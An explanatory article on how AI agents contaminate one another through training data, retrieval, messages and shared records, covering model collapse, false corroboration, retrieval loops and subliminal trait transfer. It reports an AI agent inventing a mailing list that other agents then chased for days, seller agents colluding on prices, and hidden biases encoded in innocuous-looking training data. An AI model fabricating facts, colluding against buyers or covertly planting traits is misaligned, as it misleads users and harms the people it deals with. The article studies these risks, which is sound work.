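# How AI agents distort one another by training on or responding to each other's outputs

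## What does it mean for AI agents to contaminate one another?

An AI agent is a program, built around an AI model, that plans a task, acts through tools such as a web browser or a database, and responds to the results. Much of what agents read, answer and learn from now comes from other agents. Contamination is a distortion in one agent's beliefs or behaviour caused by taking in another agent's output. It can happen without malice or any unusual failure.

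Agent A summarises a company's annual report. The company's debt is $410 million, but A copies $630 million from the previous year's column and publishes its summary on the web. Agent B, which is writing an article about the same industry for somebody else, finds the summary and repeats the $630 million figure. A month later, A searches for the company's debt to update its summary, finds B's article and records that an outside source confirms the figure. The error now appears in two documents and A is more confident in it, though neither agent has checked the figure against the annual report.

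Misread observations may take more steps than fabricated facts to produce a visible symptom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces failed runs of agent teams from the symptom back to the step where the fault began. In one collection of such runs, the median gap was 5 steps for fabricated facts and 8.5 for misread observations, though only ten of the runs involved a misread observation.

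### Agents, loops and anchors

Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a program as an agent only if it runs a cycle of planning, acting and observing. They define a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge, whether through messages or a shared folder. A and B therefore form a multi-agent system, although nobody designed them to work together. Such unplanned systems may well be the most common kind. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few connect their agents on purpose, but that different employees' agents can still interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

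Synthetic content is text, code, data or images that an AI model generated, whether true or false. If A had copied the right column, its summary would still have been synthetic but would not have harmed B. Some researchers use "contamination" more broadly. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it for corrupted information from any outside source that looks plausible where it enters and distorts later steps. The narrower sense, in which the source is another agent, is the one that matters for loops. "Belief" is shorthand for whatever an agent takes as given, which may be a passage in its input, a number in its notes or a tendency the model learned in training.

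In a feedback loop, an output returns, changed or not, as an input to the agents that produced it or to others like them. Contamination occurs when B repeats A's figure, but the loop closes only when A reads B's article. An external anchor is information that enters from outside the loop, such as a measurement, an original record or a human observation. In the example, the anchor is the annual report, which was available throughout.

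### Four channels

One agent's output can reach another through training data, retrieved documents, messages and memory, or shared records and prices. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Channel | How the output gets in | Time for one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A developer collects text, agents' output included, and trains a new model on it | Months |
| Retrieved documents | An agent searches for material and places what it finds in the model's input | Hours to weeks |
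| Messages and memory | Agents write to one another, or read notes that an agent stored earlier | Seconds for a message, days or more for a note |
| Shared records and prices | Agents act on a file, database or market that other agents have changed | Seconds or less in a market, longer for a file |

A and B used retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Somebody can find and correct the page that a retrieved error came from, but an error learned in training is stored in the model itself, with no link to its source.

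An agent with memory can contaminate itself. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that store early errors as assumptions and later come across them again as apparent corroboration. Contamination can also spread through several channels within one small system. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) used a chain of four agents with separate working contexts and planted contamination only in the first. Any contamination in the later agents must therefore have reached them through a shared registry, tool-call results or direct messages.

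### Drift, loss of variety and false corroboration

Drift is movement away from the truth. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give an example from a chain of four agents that write financial analysis. Boeing's cost of goods sold enters the chain as $71.2 billion, when the true value is $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% rise that did not happen, and the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions. The last agent, which has no access to the source documents, approves the text as well-reasoned.

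Agents' outputs can lose variety even when each one is true and competent. Agents that share a model start with little variety. In one experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of a software project. In another, several agents in several runs gave their first short story the same title, although nobody had suggested a subject. These similarities seem to come from the shared model rather than from copying, so they are not yet contamination. Training the next model on such outputs can reduce variety further, which is part of what researchers call model collapse.

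False corroboration means treating several copies of one claim as independent confirmations. One case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on different companies' models share a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, even though people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Reid and colleagues conclude that each agent took the file as proof that the list was real. But the file existed only because of o3's claim, so it was not independent evidence that the claim was true.

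These distortions can occur separately. In the example of the company's debt, the figure stays at $630 million on both passes, but A's confidence changes. Testing A's accuracy before and after would not detect that change.

### Errors, attacks and collusion

A's mistake with the columns is an ordinary single-agent error. Contamination starts when B adopts the figure. Testing each agent alone can catch A's mistake but not its spread to B. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had already made the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

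A deliberate attack can use the same channels. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes how a compromised agent could insert subtle errors into public code or Wikipedia entries, misleading every agent that relies on them. The chains that Singh and Pawar study have no attacker, and their agents follow instructions faithfully, so a defence designed only to detect intruders would miss the contamination.

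Collusion is harder to distinguish from contamination. Anthropic had between three and eight agents compete as sellers with identical costs, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message one another privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public board of listings. Each agent's behaviour depended on the others' output, but the listed prices were real and misled no seller. Colluding also made the agents better at their own task, at the buyers' expense, whereas contamination makes an agent worse at its own task.

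### Loops that correct

Agents that read one another's work can also improve it. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, the forum agents found 266 flaws. Agents that worked independently found 21, but they used about a quarter of the computation and searched a narrower range of code. Within the same parts of the code, the two methods were about equally efficient, so reading one another's work did no visible harm. Reviewers in this setting can test a claimed flaw against the code, which gives them a check that doesn't depend on other agents' outputs.

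Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, measured how often later agents repaired or spoiled earlier agents' answers. One agent proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, a second solved the question after seeing that proposal, and a third revised the result. In both later roles, all three models he tested repaired more answers than they spoiled. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet 4 in the middle role, where it repaired 10.0% and spoiled 0.25%. These appear to be shares of all answers, so we can't tell from them what fraction of the wrong answers it repaired. Errors by the first agent were still the strongest predictor of failure.

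### A simple model of accumulation

An agent may reject a misleading input, revise it or adopt it, and the layout of the system then determines who receives the response, a process that *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models agent by agent. A much cruder model needs only two numbers. It is an illustration and does not describe any measured system:

error next round = g × error now + b

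Error is the share of claims in circulation that are wrong. After correction, each round carries over g times the existing error and adds b in new error. If g is below 1, error settles at b / (1 − g), where it stays the same from one round to the next. With b at 1%, error settles at 5% when g is 0.8 and at 20% when g is 0.95. When g is 1, all existing error carries over, so error grows by one percentage point a round, without limit in the model, though a real share can't exceed 100%. Above 1, the growth compounds, which could happen where one wrong claim gives rise to several, like Boeing's cost figure.

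The error in the early rounds is a poor guide to where it will settle. Starting from zero error, the loop with g = 0.8 reaches 3.4% after five rounds and the loop with g = 0.95 reaches 4.5%, although the second will level off four times as high. How long five rounds take depends on the channel. They may take seconds in a market, but five generations of training take years.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, analyse a fuller relative of this model. People in a network exchange information with one another and with an AI system, and the AI system retrains on what circulates among them. With e for the average distortion among people and q for the distortion in AI output, their equations reduce to:

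e next = (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α × e + μ × q]

q next = γ × q + (1 − γ) × e

Bos and Bosi prove that distortion converges only if a single amplification factor stays below 1. Without the filtering of AI content that they add as a policy, the condition is (1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ] < 1, where δ is the share of distortion that verification or forgetting removes, μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is how strongly the network amplifies what it passes on. If α is 1.2 and μ is 0.3, verification or forgetting has to remove a little over 12% of the distortion each period. The condition does not include the weight of older data in retraining, so keeping more of that data slows the loop but does not affect whether it is stable. The result is purely theoretical and rests on a linear approximation that holds near the truth, but it requires no malicious actors.

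### What raises and lowers the carry-over

Treating g as constant is a simplification, because copying, misplaced trust and retelling all raise it. An agent that copies a claim unchanged carries over all of its error. Misplaced trust had a similar effect in the experiments of *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), where agents moved towards another agent's specific wrong answer even when they held enough evidence to correct it. Retelling makes errors harder to detect. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the output of the first agent in their chain and asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims without access to the sources. It caught 72.0% of the wrong figures in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the last agent's.

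Checks against an external anchor lower g, and where they happen in the chain matters a great deal. In a further run of the same chain, 60.7% of the planted errors survived to the end without checks, 58.4% survived when only the finished text was checked, and 16.2% survived when the same check ran after every handoff and corrections were passed along. The checking program compared the agents' figures with known correct values, which an agent outside a laboratory may not have. An anchor also has no effect unless an agent consults it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* covers one agent team for which 90% of runs contained evidence against the error that the agents never used.

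Making agents trust all messages less would be a poor remedy, because corrections also arrive as messages from other agents. Anthropic tested groups of four agents in which the facts shared by all members favoured the wrong option and facts known to single members favoured the right one. Groups built on its model Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An agent would fail this test if it either doubted every message or followed the majority. It has to trust selectively, which requires some indication of where a claim came from. But in a chain like Singh and Pawar's, each agent receives only the previous agent's text.

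## What happens when models are trained on other models' outputs?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the public web. In fine-tuning, a developer or customer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. Earlier models' outputs can enter the training data at either stage. A developer may unknowingly collect web pages written by agents, or may deliberately have one model generate examples for another. Agents that only search for or exchange one another's text, without training on it, can also lose variety.

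Most research on training models on other models' outputs concerns model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, the model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, it settles on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety.

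### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three errors that compound over generations: finite samples, limited model capacity and imperfect learning.

They treat finite samples as the main cause. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain disease and a perfect model reproduces this rate exactly. If the model generates 1,000 documents, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that none mentions the disease. If none does, a successor trained only on those documents cannot bring it back. The shares of common topics also fluctuate randomly, but they start much further from zero. In this simple setting, topics drop out one by one until only one remains, and each topic's chance of being the last equals its original share.

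Limited capacity matters when a model cannot represent the real pattern however much data it has. A single bell curve fitted to a population with two separate peaks will put too much probability in the gap between them. If this were the only source of error, the error would not grow after the first generation, because a second bell curve can copy the first one exactly. Imperfect learning refers to errors that would remain even with unlimited data and capacity, such as those caused by biases in the training procedure. These sources of error also interact, since a model with more capacity may correct for noise in its sample or reproduce the noise more faithfully.

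### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on language by fine-tuning Meta's OPT-125m on a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 125 million parameters, which was already small in 2024. They then gave it each block of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) from the collection, had it write the next 64, and trained the next generation of the model on what it wrote. They measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting real text it has not seen. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut perplexity from 115 to 34.

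Later generations of models performed worse. Performance fell slightly when a random 10% of the original data was included in every round of training, and further when none was. More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model assigned high probability, but there was also a growing tail of text that the original would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

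The text generation method may have contributed to the loss of variety. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones before any retraining.

### A worked example

The loss of variety is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance. Each generation draws 100 samples from the last one's curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, meaning that it chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is on average a little too small:

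expected variance next = (1 − 1/100) × variance now

The expected variance therefore falls by 1% each generation, to about 37% of the original after 100 generations. A few runs with unusually high variance raise this average. In the median run, variance falls to about 13% of the original. The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started.

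Now let 10 of the 100 samples in every round be real observations. If we ignore drift in the mean, the equation becomes:

expected variance next = 0.99 × (0.9 × variance now + 0.1 × true variance)

The variance settles near 91% of its true value. Like the external anchors in the simple model of accumulation, the real observations put back some of what each round loses. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

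| What each new curve is fitted to | Expected variance after 100 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last curve | 37% | 0% |
| 99 samples from the last curve and 1 real observation | 56% | 50% |
| 90 samples from the last curve and 10 real observations | 91% | 91% |
| All earlier data, plus 100 new samples from the last curve | 98% | 98% |

Counting the drift in the mean raises the long-run values in the two mixed rows to about two-thirds and 95%, because the gap between the real and modelled means spreads out the combined sample.

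Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this case using a different estimator, which corrects the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100. The average variance over many runs then stays constant, but in any single run it still shrinks to zero with probability 1. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates the same process with maximum likelihood and, in a second version, adds random noise to the estimates. Both versions collapse, but the noisy one does so much faster.

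### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the last row of the table, only the first generation's data is real, and by the hundredth generation it makes up 1% of the total. The variance still barely shrinks, because the newest samples make up a smaller share of the data each round. Once the data spans k generations, that share is 1/k, and the expected loss of variance in that round is 1/(100k²). These losses add up to less than 2%, however long the process runs.

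Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this difference central to their case that the public has misunderstood model collapse. The studies that first raised the alarm mostly replaced the data, training each new model only on its predecessor's output. In practice, earlier data remains available after a model is trained. Schaeffer and colleagues cite experiments and proofs in which average error on real data grows without limit under replacement but stays bounded when synthetic data accumulates alongside real data. They are not neutral, since Schaeffer co-wrote one of the main studies in favour of accumulation, but the Gaussian arithmetic supports them on this point.

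Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some refer to a rise in average error, others to shrinking variance, lost rare cases or invented content. Teams using different definitions can therefore disagree about the same result. In an experiment with an image generator, the error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team counted any increase as collapse, while another counted only unlimited growth and concluded that keeping the data had prevented collapse. The OPT-125m results are ambiguous in the same way. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that perplexity rose at first and then settled 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. That is a real loss, but it would count as collapse only under the first team's definition.

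Their argument about time is less reassuring than it looks, because rare cases disappear much sooner than total collapse occurs. In the simple setting where topics drop out one by one, the number of generations until only one topic is left grows with the amount of data multiplied by the entropy, a measure of variety, of the starting distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But something expected to appear once in a sample has a 37% chance of being lost in the first generation, whatever the size of the sample.

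Schaeffer and colleagues accept this. They forecast that average error will not grow catastrophically, but that models will lose some rare cases, and they don't know how many or how fast. As data accumulates, rare cases become a smaller share of the archive but remain in it. A model can still lose them if its developer trains on a sample of the archive, which is probably closer to what developers do. In 2025, error appeared to stabilise with sampling too, but nobody had proved that it must.

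### How much real data is enough?

There is probably no single safe share of synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) gives different upper limits for different tasks. Theoretical results also differ because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to old data, whether new real data keeps arriving and how the model learns.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum likelihood estimation when synthetic data is added to an original real dataset. They prove that, under standard statistical assumptions, a model can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data falls towards zero. They also construct cases that break some of those assumptions, in which collapse can be arbitrarily fast even though the original data is still in the training set.

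Fresh real data in every round allows a more general guarantee. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, have each round add new real samples and new synthetic samples to everything collected before. Nobody has to tell the two apart. They make two main assumptions. With clean data alone, the learning method's error must fall at least as fast as n^(−p), where n is the number of samples and p measures how fast the method learns. The measure of distance between distributions must also be convex, so that a mixture is never further from the truth than the weighted average of its parts. If α is the real share of each round's new data, they prove that error after t rounds falls roughly as:

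t^(−min(p, α))

The model thus approaches the true distribution with any fixed share of real data above zero, but perhaps very slowly. For a method with p = 0.5, halving the error bound takes four times as many rounds with clean data, but about 1,000 times as many with 10% real data.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model of about OPT-125m's size for 50 rounds on Wikipedia text. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its predictions of real text steadily worsened. With 10% real data, it kept most of its variety and its predictions continued to improve. The theory does not strictly cover this experiment, because language models usually minimise cross-entropy, a form of maximum likelihood, which does not directly meet the theory's assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the incoming real data is representative. If that data has a constant bias,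 the model converges to the biased distribution.

Even less real data can prevent collapse in some simpler models. *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025, a preprint of work published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026) studies exponential families, which are distributions that a fixed set of averages describes completely and which include many textbook cases. These models always collapse when they are repeatedly refitted by maximum likelihood to only their own output. In several examples, adding one outside observation in each round of retraining prevents this, however many synthetic samples are used.

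One observation in a million can hold sampling noise in check because it pulls the model consistently towards the truth. This pull moves the model's parameters by only about a millionth of their scale each round. Sampling noise moves them by about a thousandth, but in random directions, so most of those steps cancel. The square of the noise accumulates, but it also adds only about a millionth each round, which is the same order as the pull.

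Preventing collapse is a low standard, however, because one real observation a round keeps only half to two-thirds of the variance in the Gaussian example. King's College London's press release, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), extends the finding to "all cases" and mentions similar evidence from restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network. In the preprint, though, the benefit depends on the model and on the outside data. The preprint also assumes far more data than parameters, a very different regime from that of large language models. Foffano's article for Marsili's institute, also titled *Lost in Retraining*, likewise presents the work as a starting point for studying realistic networks.

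### Why checked synthetic data can improve a model

These results do not mean that synthetic data is harmful in itself. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 maths problems correctly, and a checking program accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The program passes 57 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so the filtered set is 93% correct. Training the model on that set can make it more accurate. The improvement comes from the checker, which adds information that the model's raw output did not contain. A checker that accepted right and wrong answers equally often would leave the set 60% correct.

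Wang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Feng and others showing that sufficiently effective verification can mitigate collapse. Code and formal mathematics suit this approach because a program can run the tests or check the proof. But filtering outputs this way can raise accuracy while reducing variety. If the model never solves a type of problem, the filtered set will contain no examples of it, and a filter that favours conventional answers will remove good unusual ones.

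Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, propose that training on a dataset should improve a model if the data is sufficiently closer to the truth than the model is, whether people or machines produced it. By this measure, a weak model can gain from a stronger one's answers. A model's own unfiltered output is about as far from the truth as the model is, plus some sampling error, so the model has little to learn from it and could get worse. This remains a hypothesis, which they developed to explain their own experiments.

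### Many models training on one another

Most of those experiments concern groups of models. Hodel and West asked whether a group of different models resists collapse better than a single model. They used two small language models, OPT-125m and GPT-2, and a fixed 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They either trained a single model on all of the text or divided it at random among 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled everything the copies had generated and divided it equally among them for the next round. They ran ten rounds and measured the average perplexity of the models in each group on real text.

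The single model performed best at first because it had the most real text to learn from. It kept its lead in cumulative performance for only three rounds with OPT-125m and two with GPT-2. Groups of one or two then deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Over all ten rounds, groups of four had the best average. When the model size increased from 125 million to 350 million parameters, the best group size over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16, mainly because the larger model collapsed faster when it trained alone. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most but had little effect on which group size performed best.

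It's hard to attribute all of this to diversity, because each model in a group of 16 trains on a sixteenth of the text and so takes in far less of the degraded material per round. Hodel and West include this in their explanation, since training on less data is an advantage once the data is worse than the model. In further tests they report, neither the amount of data nor the number of models could account for the whole pattern. Their models differed only in which random slice of one dataset they received. Commercial models differ in more ways but also share much of their training data, so the experiment could understate or overstate the benefit in practice.

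In a larger network, it also matters which models train on which. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats models as points on a graph, with arrows showing whose outputs each one trains on. Over unlimited rounds, and across a wide range of learning settings, a model collapses if and only if a path of arrows leads to it from an unstable source. One model in the paper's example trains only on synthetic data but does not collapse, because the only model it learns from draws on stable sources. A developer could therefore misjudge the risk by looking only at how much of a dataset is synthetic, without knowing which models produced the synthetic part and what those models had learned from.

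### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Filtering can remove false or repetitive text, but a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A researcher instructs a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model, which never received the cat instruction, then trains on 10,000 of the remaining examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers enthusiastically that it likes cats best.

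The numbers carry the trait because the instruction slightly changes how often the teacher produces each digit. Schrodi and others, cited by Nief and colleagues, found that the effect depends on the few positions where teacher and student would have produced different outputs, and that excluding those positions from training stopped the transfer. A student can match the teacher's digits either by learning only the digits or by becoming more like the teacher in general. It is still unclear why training sometimes makes the student more like the teacher in general.

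The teacher and student usually come from the same base model, and *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the effect as particularly strong when they do. The paper finds the effect for preferences about animals and faces, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters that process both images and text. Transfer became stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data. An agent's developer may well use the same base model for teacher and student without intending to, for example by fine-tuning a model on the logs of agents built on it.

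The effect also depends on the fine-tuning method, the preference and the model. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, and not when they updated all of the model's parameters. The add-on's size depends on a setting called its rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank they tried, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no transfer.

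The student also had to receive similar surrounding text in training and in use. In one test, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. It was then trained at rank 32 with its default system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation). After training, it named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt. These percentages are approximate because the scoring counted any answer containing the word, and some trained models chose "wolverine" for related reasons.

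Complex ideas seem harder to pass on than simple preferences. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), teachers given a bias through a prompt passed on even single concepts in only one of the four models tested, and a statement such as "AI is superior to humans" did not transfer. The paper then develops a stronger way to encode a bias in the data, which matters more for deliberate attacks than for accidental transfer.

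Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon a fragile artifact, and their evidence is good for open models but weaker for commercial ones. Cloud and colleagues obtained their most consistent results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through the company's own service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses LoRA or whether the effect has another cause there. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) names another influence in its title. Regularisation discourages a model from moving too far or fitting its data too closely, and it is one of the measures that prevent collapse in some of Jangjoo and colleagues' models. A developer who uses it to prevent collapse could therefore strengthen subliminal learning.

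If full training does remove the effect, accidental transfer is more likely in fine-tuning than in web pretraining, which updates every parameter and mixes the output of many unrelated models. Developers could not spot the risk by reading the fine-tuning data, because the examples are only numbers. If they recorded which model generated the examples, they could at least check whether teacher and student share a base model.

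## What happens when agents look up text that agents wrote?

An agent can take in another agent's text without training on it, by finding it in a search. Suppose someone asks an agent for the best budget laptops. The agent searches the web, reads a few pages and writes an answer. A blogger expands the answer into an article and publishes it, and a search engine indexes it. When the next person asks about budget laptops, the agent finds the article among its results. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) calls this loop epistemic recursion, but the paper proposes a redesign of the web and does not measure the effect.

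Each pass takes only as long as publishing and indexing, which may be a few days, and the model stays the same. New pages also get frequent chances to appear in answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) covers 90 days of generative search engines' daily answers to commercial questions. These engines answer in prose with a handful of links. They wrote new search queries each time a question was asked, ranked pages by how well their meaning matched those queries, and cited mostly the top-ranked pages. The pages and brands that users saw changed from week to week.

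A retrieved page also has far more influence than the same page in a training set. It may be one of only ten pages that the model reads just before answering, whereas a training page is one of perhaps billions and shifts the model very slightly. Small samples also lose variety faster. Even a view that appears on one page in ten has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being absent from ten pages drawn at random.

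### How much synthetic text do agents find?

Estimates of how much of the web is written with AI range from a tenth to a half, mainly because they count different things. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on 10,000 English-language pages from a July 2026 web archive and found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them. Many of the sampled pages are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and Pew warns in its methodology that they are not a random subset. In early 2026, the detector flagged about 9% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

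Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) puts the AI share of newly published articles at about 50%, where it has stayed since early 2025. Graphite counts only articles, whereas Pew's sample covers pages of every kind. Human and AI writing also overlap, because people use AI to outline, draft or edit their own work (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026).

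Druck and Smith (2026) estimate in *RAG Collapse* that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. They used about 1,000 questions, most of which asked for comparisons of products, brands or places. For the other questions, the share was lower, at 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. The estimates rely on a single detector, GPTZero, and count pages it labelled "Mixed" as well as those it labelled "AI". Their margins of error, about one percentage point either way, cover sampling but not the detector's mistakes.

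An independent audit found a lower figure. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A different detector, Pangram, classed about 16% of the pages the chatbots cited as AI-generated. Druck and Smith's January figure for questions that don't ask for comparisons is similar, so the choice of questions probably explains much of the gap.

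In 2025, Graphite found that most AI-generated articles did not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, according to TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds*. This is consistent with the newer estimates, because most AI-generated articles may never reach an agent even if AI wrote a large share of the pages agents read.

### A model that reads its own answers

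None of these figures measures how often an agent finds text that began as its own answer. Druck and Smith simulated that case. They work at Graphite, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in how AI systems choose their sources, but they are unusually open about their paper's methods and limits.

Druck and Smith collected 1,019 questions and began each simulation with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in response to the question. In each round, a model answered the question ten times using the available pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the answer, and those articles became available as sources in the next round. Druck and Smith call these articles self-authored because the same model wrote them from its own answers to the same question.

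The three versions of the simulation differ in how quickly self-authored pages arrive. Replace All swaps every page for a new article in each round. Replace One swaps a single original page per round, so none are left after ten rounds at most. Search, the most realistic version, removes no pages and adds one article per round. A search then selects the ten most relevant passages for the model to read.

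For comparison questions, Druck and Smith count a round as collapsed if all ten answers name exactly the same items. Other questions have no list of items to compare, so GPT-5.2 judges whether pairs of answers are paraphrases, and a round counts as collapsed if every pair checked passes. To save money, they checked only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, which would miss a single differing answer about 8% of the time. Collapse means only that the answers are the same, whether or not they are true. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single correct answer, for which identical answers would be a good sign.

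Of 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 Chat, which answered 101 comparison questions and 57 others in each version.

| Version | Rounds | Comparison questions collapsed, first round → last | Other questions collapsed, first round → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | 10 | 3.0% → 88.1% | 29.8% → 91.2% |
| Replace One | 20 | 3.0% → 88.1% | 21.1% → 94.7% |
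| Search | 30 | 2.0% → 77.2% | 31.6% → 75.4% |

The comparison questions give clearer evidence because almost none of them had collapsed at the start. Nearly a third of the other questions in the Search version already had uniform answers before the model saw any of its own writing. In a larger run of the Search version with GPT-5.2, however, the share of questions that had collapsed rose from 7.0% to 73.9% among 742 further comparison questions and from 7.8% to 83.3% among 102 further questions of the other kind. Druck and Smith tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only in Replace One, where 69% to 98% of questions had collapsed by the end. In a control without self-authored pages, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict.

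One of the questions was who the best current streamers are on Twitch, a live video site. GPT-5.2's first ten answers differed in structure and names. By the fifth round of Replace One, all ten named the same streamers. One streamer from half of the first answers was now in all ten, and another who had appeared often was in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers remained each time, much as chance decides which topic remains when a model trains on its own output. Across the Search runs, even among items that every first-round answer had named, about 7% to 10% were missing by the end.

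A single self-authored page had a large effect. After one swap in Replace One, when such a page made up 10% to 20% of the sources, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 3.0% to 22.8%. Replacing all the pages at once raised it only to 28.7%.

The Search results also show why keeping the original data protects a model less in retrieval than in training. The original pages stay in the pool, but they affect the answer only if the search selects them. The model reads only ten passages, and self-authored passages made up a larger share of those ten than of the pool.

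Some of Druck and Smith's design choices slowed collapse. They turned the answers into articles because raw answers had caused faster collapse, and they used the search tool's default passage length, while longer passages also sped up collapse. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more items were somewhat more resistant to collapse.

### Does a model prefer its own writing?

A single page can have this much effect only if the model relies on it more than on the others. Druck and Smith examined the second round of Replace One, in which one self-authored page competes with the original pages. GPT-5.2 Chat cited self-authored pages at a rate of 38.9% (coincidentally the same as their estimate for ChatGPT's sources in January), compared with 9.4% for original pages that the detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% for those it classed as human-written. Being machine-written therefore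 made little difference by itself. About 40% of the original pages were AI-generated, yet very few comparison questions had collapsed before the self-authored pages were added.

The gap might exist because self-authored pages are better. GPT-5.2 scored every page on eight qualities and rated the self-authored ones higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. Druck and Smith therefore compared only pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. Among these 75 self-authored pages and 118 originals, the gap narrowed but remained large, at 38.2% against 13.3%. Using a regression that adjusted for all eight scores, they estimated the advantage of self-authorship at 26 percentage points.

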